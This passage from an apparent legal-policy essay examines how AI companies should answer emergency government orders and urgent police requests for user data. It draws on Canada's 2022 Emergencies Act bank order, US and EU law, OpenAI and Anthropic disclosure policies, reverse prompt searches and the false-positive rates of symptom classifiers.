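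Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the government can make emergency regulations without a separate declaration of emergency. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including changing other laws. A company that asks for the legal basis of a British order may therefore be pointed to a very broad power, and its protection comes from the conditions on that power. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or security, the need must be urgent, and existing law must be too slow or too weak to meet it. The regulations must also be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The government did not use these powers even for COVID-19, relying mainly on public health legislation and a new Act.

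Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) defines a national emergency as an urgent, critical and temporary situation that Canada cannot deal with effectively under any other law. The situation must also either endanger Canadians seriously enough to exceed a province's capacity or authority, or threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. The Act divides emergencies into four kinds, and an epidemic would be a public welfare emergency. In that kind of emergency, the government may restrict travel, evacuate areas, requisition property and direct people to provide essential services that they are competent to provide, but the Act's list of powers does not mention personal data.

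An official could still argue that searching records is an "essential service", and an AI company is plainly competent to search its own logs. The government did something similar in 2022, when its proclamation placed new reporting duties for crowdfunding and payment firms under the heading of essential services. Listing the powers in law limits what officials can argue, but they can still dispute what each power covers.

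The Act also forbids the government from using its powers in an international emergency to censor or control the communication of information. The provisions on public welfare emergencies contain no such ban. A Canadian operator ordered to stop its assistant from discussing a treatment would therefore have to argue that the order falls outside the listed powers or breaches the constitution.

| | United States | United Kingdom | Canada |
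|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One year, renewable without limit | 30 days, after which ministers can make new regulations | 30 days for public order, 60 for international, 90 for public welfare and 120 for war, all renewable |
| Parliamentary control | Congress can end the emergency by a joint resolution, which the president can veto | Regulations lapse unless both Houses approve them within seven days of receiving them | Either House can end the declaration by voting against it |
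| Judicial review | Courts rarely question whether an emergency exists, but they check whether Congress granted the power | Courts can strike down regulations, including for breaching human rights | Courts check whether the government had reasonable grounds; the Supreme Court will consider how strictly |

A time limit does little if renewal is easy. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than 45 years later. In Canada, the government has 60 days after a declaration ends to open an inquiry, which must report to Parliament within 360 days, according to Courthouse Libraries BC, a legal information service. Judges have often been a weak check on emergency declarations. *Not Such an Emergency* (Administrative Law Matters, 2026) describes "reflexive deference" as the norm when courts in Britain and countries with related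 legal systems review them.

### Canada's order to the banks

In late January 2022, a convoy of truck drivers and their supporters filled central Ottawa to protest COVID-19 rules, and other groups blocked border crossings. On 14 February, the Canadian government declared a public order emergency, using the Emergencies Act for the first time. The next day it issued the *Emergency Economic Measures Order* (2022), which required private companies to identify protesters among their customers.

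The order required banks, credit unions, insurers, crowdfunding platforms and payment firms to stop dealing with any "designated person". The term covered anyone directly or indirectly engaged in a prohibited activity, such as joining an assembly likely to lead to a breach of the peace. These institutions also had to determine "on a continuing basis" whether they held such a person's property. If they had reason to believe they did, they had to report the property and any related transactions without delay to the federal police or the domestic intelligence service.

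The police gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and entities, and the institutions temporarily froze about 257 accounts, according to the Federal Court of Appeal's decision in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The government revoked the declaration on 23 February, which also ended the order.

A bank's lawyer applying the five checks on 15 February would have found a published declaration in the proper form. The order cited the section of the Act it rested on. It named banks, and it covered property and transactions but not, for example, a customer's emails to the bank. It was in force, and the Federal Court could review it. The bank therefore had good reason to treat the order as binding. An AI company would have stopped at the third check, because the order did not cover a chatbot provider that neither raised funds nor handled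 payments. The order ended on 23 February, so a bank that kept reporting customers after that date could not have relied on it.

The order still left many decisions to the banks. JD Supra's *Ottawa Issues Emergencies Act Proclamation, Order and Regulations*, a law-firm note from the time, pointed out that firms would have to decide for themselves whether to act on names they received, and could be prosecuted for non-compliance. Another, Mondaq's *emergency order impact on insurers*, observed that the financial regulator had given insurers no guidance. When the banks asked the police how to identify designated persons, officers told them to "leverage the news" and use what they could find on the internet and social media.

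In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled the declaration unlawful, and in January 2026 three appeal judges unanimously agreed. The disruption was serious, and at one border blockade in Alberta the police had seized weapons and charged four people with conspiracy to murder. But the intelligence service had never assessed the protests as a threat to national security in the sense the Act required, and the head of the federal police had written that officers had not yet used all the tools available. Police had also cleared the busiest blocked bridge the day before the declaration, after an ordinary court injunction.

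For companies that hold data, the judges' ruling on the order itself matters more. The Federal Court of Appeal found that disclosing information about accounts breached the right against unreasonable search, but that freezing the accounts did not, because it gave the police no information about the customer. The judges accepted that the government faced a serious crisis and was pursuing a pressing aim. They objected that banks, "effectively deputized" as agents of the police, had to hand over financial records without a warrant when the records might be evidence against the customer. The order required only a low standard of belief, and customers had no way to challenge the disclosure. The judges also found it "troubling in the extreme" that banks might have had to identify people from news and social media.

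The court also described how the government could have written a better order. It could have:

- barred the police from using the information to prosecute people, or required a court's permission first;
- given the banks a reliable source for the names;
- set a higher standard of suspicion;
- required someone to authorise each disclosure beforehand;
- created a way for customers to challenge it.

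An AI company that receives an emergency order for user data could ask for the same things, and an official acting in good faith should be able to grant some of them quickly. The ministry in the hypothetical epidemic could promise in writing that no police force would see the fever list. Singapore's experience with contact tracing showed that such a promise protects people much more if it is in the order itself.

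The Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal on 22 October 2026, according to its docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). Written arguments run until May 2027, and the court has not set a hearing date. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), the government argues that the lower courts judged its decision with "20/20 hindsight" instead of asking whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew at the time. It says the lower courts' approach would hamper governments in future crises.

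That argument has some support. The official inquiry, led by Justice Paul Rouleau, heard from the prime minister and eight other ministers and concluded in February 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. The appeal judges answered that ministers deserve deference on whether to use emergency powers, but not on whether Parliament's conditions for using them were met. Even if the Supreme Court sides with the government on the declaration, the ruling on disclosure could stand, because it doesn't depend on the declaration having been unjustified.

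### Compulsion without a declaration

A government may not need to declare an emergency to restrict an AI company's models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The article calls the result a de facto licensing system, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

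American export controls normally rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a permanent law. An order under it does not lapse after 30 days, and Congress does not have to vote to keep it in force. Congress also exempted most decisions under the Act from the usual rules for challenging a government agency in court, though a company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional. In some ways, a company has fewer protections against an ordinary export control order than a Canadian bank had against an emergency order.

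The June action shows how much pressure a government can apply, although it concerned access to models rather than user data and does not show that export controls could be used to obtain anyone's conversations. A company that has just lost its best products for 19 days may be less willing to contest the next demand, on any subject. Its legal office should therefore ask which law a demand rests on, even if no emergency has been declared, and should not assume that the lack of a declaration makes the demand voluntary.

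### Deciding before a court does

An obvious objection to this checking is that courts rule too late to help a company with a 48-hour deadline. Canada's order lasted eight days, but the first judgment on it took nearly two years, and a final one will come more than five years after the protests.

The incentives also favour handing the data over. Breaching an order under the Emergencies Act can bring up to five years in prison, while the Economic Measures Order protected companies that complied from civil lawsuits. Banks therefore risked prosecution if they refused to report a customer they should have reported, but had little to fear from reporting the wrong one, at least if they were following the order.

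A company should not decide for itself whether the emergency is real. Rouleau disagreed with the four judges who ruled against the government, even though they all had months and a large body of evidence. A legal office with two days and news reports is unlikely to do better. If every company could ignore an emergency it thought exaggerated, governments would also be less able to act in real ones. There should be rare exceptions, such as a decree from an official with no power to issue one.

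The company is in a much better position to judge what the order covers. It can read the order to see whether it names companies of its kind, whether it covers conversations, and when it ends. If the order does not cover the data, the company can decline and explain why, without disputing that there is an epidemic. Sometimes the order will be unclear, particularly if it uses broad phrases such as "essential services". The company can then ask the ministry to put its interpretation in writing, which gives a court something definite to review.

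If the order seems to apply but looks unlawful, the company should start with steps it can undo. It can preserve the records and ask a court to suspend the order before it discloses them. Disclosure can't be reversed the way a bank account freeze can, and Canada's order put no limit on how the police could use the information they received. Preserving data also carries some risk because it overrides the company's deletion schedule, so the company should preserve only the disputed records and delete the copy when the dispute ends.

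Courts can sometimes act in time if someone asks them to. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills on 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The companies sued immediately, and the Supreme Court ruled against the seizure on 2 June because Congress had not authorised it. Israel's Supreme Court ruled on its government's phone tracking in 2020 while the tracking continued. In Canada, the first challenge reached the Federal Court on 17 February 2022, three days after the government declared an emergency. A company that has a lawyer and a draft application ready before any emergency has a better chance of an early hearing than one that starts preparing when the government's request arrives.

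Even a few weeks may be too long in an epidemic. If contacting patients early would prevent many infections, and a company challenges a defensible order in court, the delay may lead to deaths. The company should weigh that risk against the harm of disclosure. Where courts never rule against the government, the checks will give the company a record of its reasons but probably no remedy. Its earlier choices about what data to keep will then matter more than any legal argument it makes.

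In the invented case, the operator can reply well within 48 hours, confirming that it has preserved this week's records and asking which provision the ministry relies on, whether that provision covers health apps and symptom reports, and when the order expires. If the ministry responds with an order that answers those questions, the operator will probably have to comply unless a court suspends the order first. Winning the case after handing over the names would not undo the disclosure.

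## Answering an urgent request for a user's data

A ministry that allows 48 hours leaves time to exchange letters and perhaps to involve a judge. A police officer who calls at two in the morning about a missing child may have no court papers and no time to get any. The company's reviewer then has an hour or so to decide whether to hand over someone's conversations on the officer's word.

The reviewer can go wrong in two ways. Wrongful compliance is helping with an illegitimate demand, such as giving a stalker an address because he posed as a detective. Wrongful refusal is turning away a legitimate demand, and someone may die as a result. Making disclosure quicker usually means fewer wrongful refusals and more wrongful compliance, so a company should spend the few minutes it has on the checks most likely to catch a bad request. A workable procedure has seven steps:

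1. Authenticate the sender through a channel that the sender did not supply.
2. Identify the legal basis, and so whether the company must comply or merely may.
3. Test the urgency by asking who is in danger, what the danger is and why a court cannot act in time.
4. Narrow the request to the accounts, kinds of data and dates that bear on the danger.
5. Disclose the minimum that could avert the harm.
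6. Record what the reviewer knew, decided and sent.
7. Notify the user as soon as that is lawful and safe.

### Confirming who is asking

A judge reviews an officer's reasons for wanting the data before signing a warrant, but nobody outside the police has reviewed an emergency request when it reaches the company. This makes emergency requests attractive to impostors. An impostor can invent a frightening story and set a deadline too short for questions, without having to forge a court order that the company could check with the court.

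A government email address is weak evidence that a request is genuine, because someone who has broken into an officer's account can send requests from it. The reviewer should look up the agency's phone number independently, call it, and ask a supervisor whether the officer and the case exist. If nobody answers, the reviewer can preserve the data and keep calling.

A web portal like OpenAI's lets a company check officers' credentials before an emergency, but a thief can steal a portal login too, so the call is still worth making. Calling adds little work, since OpenAI received only 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, or about one a week, according to its *Trust & transparency*.

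### What American law compels and what it allows

Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, the government needs a subpoena, a court order or a warrant to demand a user's data from a provider, depending on the type of data. The Act forbids a provider to volunteer its users' communications, with some exceptions. One exception lets a provider release communications that relate to an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury and that the danger requires disclosure without delay.

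An officer who invokes this exception is therefore asking for voluntary help, however official the form looks, and a company can decline without breaching the Act. The exception gives a company that agrees only limited permission to disclose data. If the company sends a user's entire history because one message was alarming, much of that data will have nothing to do with the emergency.

All this assumes that the Act covers AI assistants, which did not exist when Congress wrote it. If it doesn't, its ban on voluntarily disclosing what users wrote wouldn't apply, and an American developer would be much freer to give conversations to the police without a warrant. *From Prompt to Production*, an article for Colorado lawyers, suggests that chat platforms may well fall under the Act because they transmit and store users' messages.

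It is harder to say whether a prompt counts as a communication when no person is at the other end. Stephanie Pell and Richard Salgado, both former federal prosecutors, argue from the law's history that it does. In their account, which Pfefferkorn quotes, Congress defined "electronic communication" broadly enough to include data that people upload for their own use. A prompt sent to an AI service for processing fits that definition. Pfefferkorn adds that courts have readily treated traffic between a browser and a website as electronic communication for more than 20 years, although a computer answers. She counts both prompts and replies as content, though courts have disagreed more about which parts of web traffic are content.

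Even then, the Act's wording does not always require a warrant. Pell and Salgado (2026), in *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act*, warn that some readings let the government compel disclosure of content without one if the user has opened it or if it is more than 180 days old. Those readings would leave assistant users with very little protection, since people normally read a reply as it appears and often keep their chats for years. Pell and Salgado want Congress to require a warrant whenever the government compels disclosure of content, and to make clear that key exceptions permit disclosure but never require it.

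For now the warrant rule depends heavily on *United States v. Warshak* (2010). In that case, a federal appeals court ruled that the Constitution requires a warrant for the content of emails held by a provider, whatever the Act allows. Best Lawyers argues that a prompt is content in the same sense, because the user composed it and entrusted it to a company. The ruling binds courts in only four states, but technology companies commonly demand a warrant everywhere. Pfefferkorn points out that xAI's policy is vaguer than OpenAI's, because xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

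The Supreme Court once held that people lose constitutional protection for bank records and dialled telephone numbers because they gave them to a company voluntarily, and a prosecutor could reply that the same is true of prompts. But the Court limited that doctrine in 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* describes the case, which concerned 127 days of a suspect's phone locations. The government's own conduct also gives the warrant argument some support, because its application for the child-safety warrant to OpenAI cited the Stored Communications Act. Pfefferkorn concedes, though, that the agent may have copied a standard template.

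The argument for requiring a warrant is strong, and a company can safely act on it before the courts settle the matter. Insisting on a warrant does little harm in a real emergency because the exception to the warrant requirement is available, and an officer has time to see a judge when there is no emergency.

### Europe's eight-hour orders

European law gives companies much less choice. Since 18 August 2026, authorities in one EU country have been able to send an order for electronic evidence directly to a provider in another, except in Denmark, according to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's guide, *E-Evidence Regulation*. A provider normally has 10 days to produce the data, but only eight hours in an emergency, according to Salgado, Propp and Giacometti (2026) in *The EU's E-Evidence Legal Framework*. An emergency means an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety,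 or to infrastructure whose failure would cause such a threat.

A judge or court must issue or approve any order for content. The crime must carry a maximum sentence of at least three years or appear on a list of mainly computer offences. A prosecutor can order subscriber details without a judge.

The provider usually sees a standard certificate, not the order itself. It can object that the certificate is incomplete or plainly mistaken, that it does not hold the data, or that complying would break another country's law. But it can do little to check whether the investigators' account is true. The regulation's preamble (Council of the EU, 2023) makes the issuing authority responsible for necessity and proportionality, and protects a provider that complies in good faith from liability to its users. A provider that fails to comply may be fined up to 2% of its worldwide annual turnover.

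| | US warrant | US emergency disclosure | EU emergency order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company comply? | Yes, unless a court sets the warrant aside | No | Yes, unless it has a recognised ground for objecting |
| Who decides that the data is needed? | A judge | The company | A judge for content; a prosecutor can decide for subscriber details |
| Deadline | Set by the warrant | None in law | Eight hours |

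The European system has an obvious weakness in emergencies. When an order for content goes to a provider based in another country, that country's authorities generally receive notice and can object. They ordinarily have 10 days to do so before the provider releases anything. In an emergency they have 96 hours, but the provider should have sent the data more than three days before that deadline. The authorities can still forbid or restrict the data's use, as Salgado and colleagues explain, but investigators may already have read it.

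A company that serves European users therefore needs someone on duty at night who can open the certificate, find the account and extract the data. The preamble recommends leniency towards very small firms that miss the eight-hour deadline because they have no night staff, as long as they respond without undue delay. It also excuses a provider that lawfully deleted the data before the order arrived, so it is still enough to reply that the data was deleted under a short retention period.

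Orders may arrive through unexpected channels. By the summer of 2026, many EU countries had not yet passed the laws needed to set up official points of contact, and Salgado and colleagues expect some foreign providers to first learn that an authority considers them covered when an order reaches a public mailbox. A reviewer shouldn't assume that such an order is either fake or real.

OpenAI's policy tells authorities outside Ireland to approach its Irish company through channels between governments, such as mutual legal assistance treaties, but the new rules let a French judge skip those channels if ChatGPT is a covered service. It probably is, since the rules extend to online services that let users interact or store data.

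### What OpenAI requires

OpenAI has applied its current policy since 1 January 2026. An official who makes an emergency request must:

- give the name and contact details of the person making it;
- describe the circumstances and the nature of the emergency;
- explain why there is no time to obtain legal process;
- specify the categories of records wanted;
- explain how the data is necessary to avert the emergency;
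- state the period that the request covers.

Most of the procedure's early steps are here. The third item is especially useful because it requires a fact the reviewer can check, such as "the duty judge is not available until nine", rather than an assertion like "this is extremely urgent".

When officials come with legal process, OpenAI requires them to identify the account unambiguously, and Pfefferkorn notes that a demand for everyone who typed a given prompt would break that rule. The list for emergency requests contains no such rule, with good reason, because the police may have only a screenshot of a suicide note with no username. But an official could then ask for data on thousands of unnamed users and still supply all six items, and OpenAI would have to refuse on the merits.

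OpenAI (2024) allowed emergency disclosure only to law enforcement agencies, but the policy now also includes "government agencies". The change is reasonable because a coastguard or a poison centre may well need data to save someone, but it also lets a health ministry use the form. OpenAI could limit the risk by adding a seventh item asking for the account or, if the official does not know it, the particular person in danger and a way to find only that person's account.

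OpenAI answers legal process only if it is consistent with international human rights norms, but it does not repeat that condition for emergencies. Police under a repressive government who want to find a dissident could report that the dissident is suicidal. The reviewer therefore has to consider whether disclosing the data could put the user in danger, and in some countries should contact a relative or a crisis service instead of the police.

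### Anthropic's support page and its privacy policy

Anthropic has published two rules that differ slightly. On its support page, it promises not to disclose user information to governments without valid legal process, except in cases of imminent physical harm or death.

The privacy policy for consumer accounts is looser. The July 2026 text that ConductAtlas captured lets Anthropic share personal data with authorities or other third parties if it has a "good-faith belief that disclosure is reasonably necessary" for one of several purposes. These include obeying the law, preventing serious harm to people or property, dealing with fraud or other illegal activity, and protecting the rights and safety of Anthropic, its users or others.

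The January 2026 version contained no warrant requirement, so it does not support critics' complaint that the July text replaced a warrant with the company's good faith. Anthropic could already give data to regulators in response to their requests or to assist investigations, and to third parties if it decided that this was necessary to protect anyone's health and safety. An older version, Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, had much the same wording.

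Anthropic's July changes widened the permission by naming law enforcement and adding harm to property and illegal activity other than fraud. But they also limited the clause on government requests to "enforceable" ones and replaced "if we determine" with a standard of reasonable necessity, which an outsider could at least argue about. Anthropic described the change as "added clarity". The wording may have changed again, because ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) lists another revision in September.

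The critics have a stronger case about the difference between the two documents. If the police asked, without a warrant, for the conversations of someone they suspect of planning a burglary, Anthropic would refuse under the support page because nobody faces physical harm. It could agree under the July policy, in order to prevent illegal activity. The most likely way to reconcile the documents is that the support page governs answers to requests, while the policy also covers reports that Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Anthropic could settle the matter by adding the support page's promise to the policy.

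The emergency test also varies. Anthropic's report on government requests for the second half of 2025, when it received no emergency requests, describes disclosure as "necessary to prevent" an emergency. The support page requires only that the information "may avert" one. If the police only hope to find a clue, a reviewer could reach different answers under the two phrases. "Necessary" is the better test for disclosing content. For a login record that might locate a dying person, "may avert" is easier to defend, because the intrusion is smaller and nobody can know beforehand which record will help.

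### Sending less, keeping a record and telling the user

A company can often disclose data in stages. To find someone, the police usually need recent login records, a phone number or an address, and a reviewer can send those before reading any of the user's conversations. If the danger is something the user is planning, the reviewer can send only the messages about the plan.

The company can preserve the remaining data in the meantime. OpenAI preserves records for 90 days on a valid US request, and for another 90 if the agency asks. An officer who wants more data can use that time to get a warrant, and the reviewer can decline the wider request without worrying that evidence will disappear. If the officer promises that legal process will follow, the company should record a due date and follow up if nothing arrives. Otherwise officers may start using emergency requests as an ordinary way to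 get data.

The reviewer's record should include the name of the person who confirmed the officer's identity, the facts that made the danger credible, and what the company withheld. It should also show what the reviewer knew at the time, because after a death or a false alarm people will judge the decision by its outcome. When an EU authority has to send an emergency order outside the official computer system, the preamble requires someone to log the exchange in that system afterwards without undue delay. A company could apply the same rule to its telephone calls.

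OpenAI normally tells users before it discloses their data to a government. It may withhold notice in an emergency if telling the user could put someone in danger. If a legal ban prevented notice, it tells the user once the ban ends. Anthropic makes similar exceptions for emergencies and for children at risk, but its support page doesn't mention telling the user later. The page should say that it will, because users who never learn of a disclosure can't complain if it was a mistake. Under the EU rules, the issuing authority is responsible for telling the person, and it may delay or omit this where the law allows.

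American courts can also forbid a company to tell a user that the government has requested their data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Digital Sneak and Peek* explains that these orders can cover chatbot conversations and can last indefinitely. In 2018 the Justice Department subpoenaed Apple for data on two Democratic members of Congress, and such orders kept the subpoena secret until 2021. A bipartisan bill, the NDO Fairness Act, would limit how long the orders last and how much they cover. Until such a law passes, a company can ask the court for an end date and record it in its calendar.

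### Tumbler Ridge and the cost of caution

Each check described so far delays or limits disclosure, and too much caution can also lead to deaths. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June.

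Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that OpenAI's abuse-detection efforts had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". Human reviewers then considered whether to tell the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. About a dozen employees looked at the account and some wanted to contact the police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which Edelson, a law firm that represents plaintiffs, retells reporting by The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI judged that the account did not meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

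A better procedure for answering requests would not have changed this, because the police did not know about the account and so could not ask about it. OpenAI was deciding whether to make a report of its own, and requiring an "imminent" threat fits such reports poorly. The requirement suits emergency disclosures, where the only reason to bypass a court is lack of time. Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI may have been right in June that nothing was imminent, but someone can be seriously dangerous without having chosen a date for an attack. We do not know whether a report would have prevented the shooting, since that depends on what the police would have found and done.

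OpenAI has since loosened its criteria. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that reviewers now consider that a user may pose a risk without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would now report the June account to the police. The company found a second account belonging to the attacker only after the attacker's name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, regular reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems, and direct contacts with Canadian police.

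The Canadian government threatened to legislate unless OpenAI made changes, and it reconvened an expert panel on online harms, according to headlines in The Logic. Solomon also met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, describes talks about letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide whether the police should be told about them. It argues that restricting access to chatbots would not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour.

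Looser criteria would lead OpenAI to report many harmless people, because very few people who write something violent go on to hurt anyone. According to Pfefferkorn, more than a tenth of the world's population uses ChatGPT every week, which is over 800 million people. If only one in a million of them wrote something that met a loose test, OpenAI would report more than 800 people to the police every week. Some would be novelists, and others would be people in despair who might stop confiding in anyone after an armed officer came to the door. OpenAI's use of specialists for hard cases is sensible, and probably better than a lower threshold alone. The company could also report in stages, giving the police a name and a short reason for concern and holding the conversations until they return with a warrant.

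### One threatened family and 100,000 fevers

Suppose the operator in the invented epidemic receives another request in the same week as the ministry's letter. A detective writes at 2 a.m. that a man has taken his elderly mother from her care home and told his sister that neither he nor his mother will wake up tomorrow. The sister has a screenshot that shows the man's email address and his question to the health assistant about how much of his mother's heart medicine would be fatal. His phone is off, and the detective wants everything on his account.

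The reviewer finds the police switchboard's number and reaches a sergeant who confirms the case. No judge is available until nine. The reviewer then checks the account, which only the operator can do, and finds the conversation shown in the screenshot, so the sister did not invent it to track her brother down. Two identifiable people may die within hours, and the data might show where they are.

The operator should help, but should not send everything the detective asked for. The reviewer sends the latest login records, which may reveal that the man connected from a hotel, and the messages about the medicine and his plans. The reviewer withholds the man's two years of conversations about his own illness, but preserves them in case the detective obtains a warrant. The reviewer records all this and sets a date to tell the man, once the police confirm that it is safe. This might take half an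 hour.

The ministry's letter is just as genuine, and its emergency may kill far more people. If one in 1,000 of the users who described a fever died, that would be 100 deaths. This is a serious argument for cooperating, and the operator can't dismiss it by saying that the ministry hasn't named anyone.

The ministry still fails the tests that the detective passed. It set a deadline of 48 hours, in which a judge could probably hear an urgent application. It also hasn't shown that it needs the names. The operator can send the ministry's advice and a number to call that same day to everyone who described a fever, without telling the ministry who they are. The detective had no such substitute, since a message to the man's phone might have hastened the deaths. The ministry's request also can't be narrowed the way the detective's could. Even if one in 1,000 of these users is in mortal danger, the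 ministry would receive the names of 99,900 people who aren't.

The demand to flag future fevers fits the emergency route even less well, because it concerns people who are not yet ill. The EU's eight-hour orders would not help the ministry either. The EU allows them only for criminal proceedings and for finding convicted people who have fled, and they do not cover real-time interception.

The operator should therefore tell the ministry that it will not release the list as an emergency disclosure, and offer to send out the advice immediately. It should add that it will treat individual cases as it treated the detective's. For example, a hospital doctor who needs to know which medicines an unconscious patient takes can call and have an answer within minutes.

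## Answering a demand to search or monitor all users

The health ministry cannot name the accounts it wants, as the detective could, because its second demand is to flag future fevers among people who have not yet written anything about being ill. When a request names an account, a judge can ask what connects that person with a crime or a danger. A demand covering everyone gives only a description, such as "typed this sentence" or "sounds feverish", and the people who match it are identified afterwards.

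When a demand names an account, the company finds a file and copies part of it, but when the demand gives only a description, the company has to search the conversations of people who have nothing to do with the matter, and it may report some of them by mistake. Most of the people whose conversations are searched will never hear about it, so the company may be the only party able to object.

### Reverse prompt searches

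The 2025 child-safety warrant to OpenAI is the first publicly known reverse prompt search. The US agency Homeland Security Investigations wanted to identify the administrator of several dark-web sites that hosted images of child abuse. According to Pfefferkorn, the agency's application quoted two distinctive prompts that the administrator had shared with an undercover agent, along with ChatGPT's responses. The agency wanted names, addresses, payment data and the other conversations of whoever had typed the prompts, and OpenAI replied with a spreadsheet.

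OpenAI presumably had to search a great many users' conversations to find that account. The warrant was still narrow, because it was very unlikely to match more than one person and the agency already had evidence that this person ran the sites. Pfefferkorn contrasts it with a demand to identify everyone who searched for a particular street address, which might catch an arsonist but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

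A long exchange with an assistant is almost unique to one user, whereas thousands of people may type "how long does a fever last". An official could also ask for everyone who wanted to know how to forge a vaccination certificate, however they worded the question. A keyword search would miss most of them, but a language model can be used to search every conversation by meaning, and it would flag novelists, journalists and worried parents along with the forgers. Reverse prompt searches could therefore reach more people than the keyword searches that police have asked Google to run.

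One sensible precaution is for the company to run the search, tell the judge how many accounts match, and wait for the judge's decision before identifying anyone. If one account matches two long passages, the judge can let the company identify it. If 4,000 accounts match, the judge learns that the warrant would expose 4,000 people, which the officer who applied for it may not have known.

### What the Supreme Court decided in Chatrie

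American courts have mostly dealt with this problem in cases about phone location data. After a robbery at a Virginia credit union in 2019, police served Google with a geofence warrant, a demand for data on every phone in a given area at a given time. The law firm Paul, Weiss describes three steps in the search. Google first gave the police anonymous data on phones within 150 metres of the building. The police narrowed the list and received more anonymous data, then narrowed it again and received three names, including Okello Chatrie's.

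On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Chatrie v. United States* that police had conducted a search under the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches, when they obtained two hours of Chatrie's location history. The government had argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by choosing to share his location with Google. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains that the majority answered that people carry smartphones to use what is on them, and that they do not give up constitutional protection by accepting an app's terms.

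Police therefore normally need a valid warrant for such data. But the Court sent the question of whether the warrant in this case was valid back to the appeals court. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson would have ruled it invalid because no judge supervised the second and third steps. A federal appeals court in New Orleans had already gone further in another case, holding that geofence warrants are "general warrants categorically prohibited by the Fourth Amendment", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. If other courts agree, judges will be unable to grant the warrants police need for this kind of search.

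The ruling probably helps AI users. The majority named emails, documents, photographs and calendars held on a company's servers as things people reasonably regard as private, though that passage was not strictly necessary to the decision. A conversation with an AI about a marriage or an illness is more like an email than a location record. Before *Chatrie*, though, state courts had disagreed about reverse keyword searches. Paul, Weiss notes that Colorado's supreme court required a warrant in 2023 and Pennsylvania's did not in 2025. Until judges decide whether reverse searches of prompts require a warrant, an AI company can reasonably insist on one and challenge any warrant that would identify more than a few people.

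It should make that challenge before it discloses anything. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the ruling would not change the outcome for Chatrie, because courts admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant, even if the warrant was defective. NC Criminal Law says Alito is probably right. A defendant who wins the argument years later may gain nothing, and people whose names the police discarded during the investigation never get to make it.

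*Chatrie* concerned stored records and a past crime. The ministry wants a company to monitor future conversations for a medical purpose, so the case would help the ministry's lawyers very little either way.

### How often the flags would be right

If the operator agreed to look for infections, it would need a classifier, a program that reads each conversation and decides whether the user probably has the disease. Assume that 0.1% of the app's 5 million users are infected, and that the classifier detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. That accuracy would be respectable for a program that has only users' descriptions to work from.

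The classifier flags 4,500 of the 5,000 infected users and misses the other 500. It also flags 1% of the 4,995,000 uninfected users, or 49,950 people. The ministry receives 54,450 names, and only about 8% of them belong to infected people.

The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = (p × s) ÷ (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of users who are infected, s is the share of infected users whom the classifier catches, and f is the share of healthy users whom it wrongly flags. Because healthy people outnumber infected ones by 999 to 1, even a small f produces a long list. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

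| Assumption | Infected users flagged | Healthy users flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4,500 | 49,950 | 8% |
| Classifier catches every infected user | 5,000 | 49,950 | 9% |
| Classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of healthy users | 4,500 | 4,995 | 47% |
| 1% of users are infected | 45,000 | 49,500 | 48% |
| 0.01% of users are infected | 450 | 49,995 | 0.9% |
| Classifier flags all 100,000 users who mention a fever | 4,500 | 95,500 | 4.5% |

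The share of flagged users who are infected depends mostly on how common the disease is and how often the classifier flags healthy people. Catching more of the infected barely changes it. Flags are therefore least reliable at the start of an outbreak, when the ministry most wants them, and at the end, when someone has to decide whether to turn the system off.

The operator also would not know the classifier's error rates. To measure them, it would need conversations from people whose infection a laboratory had confirmed or ruled out, and few such conversations would exist early in an epidemic. The rates would also change over time. The classifier would flag more people without the disease during flu season, and some users would stop mentioning fevers once they learned that the app reported them. If the errors were random, about 480,000 people without the disease would appear on the list at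 least once over ten weeks. But the errors would probably recur for the same people, and someone with a chronic illness that causes fevers might appear every week.

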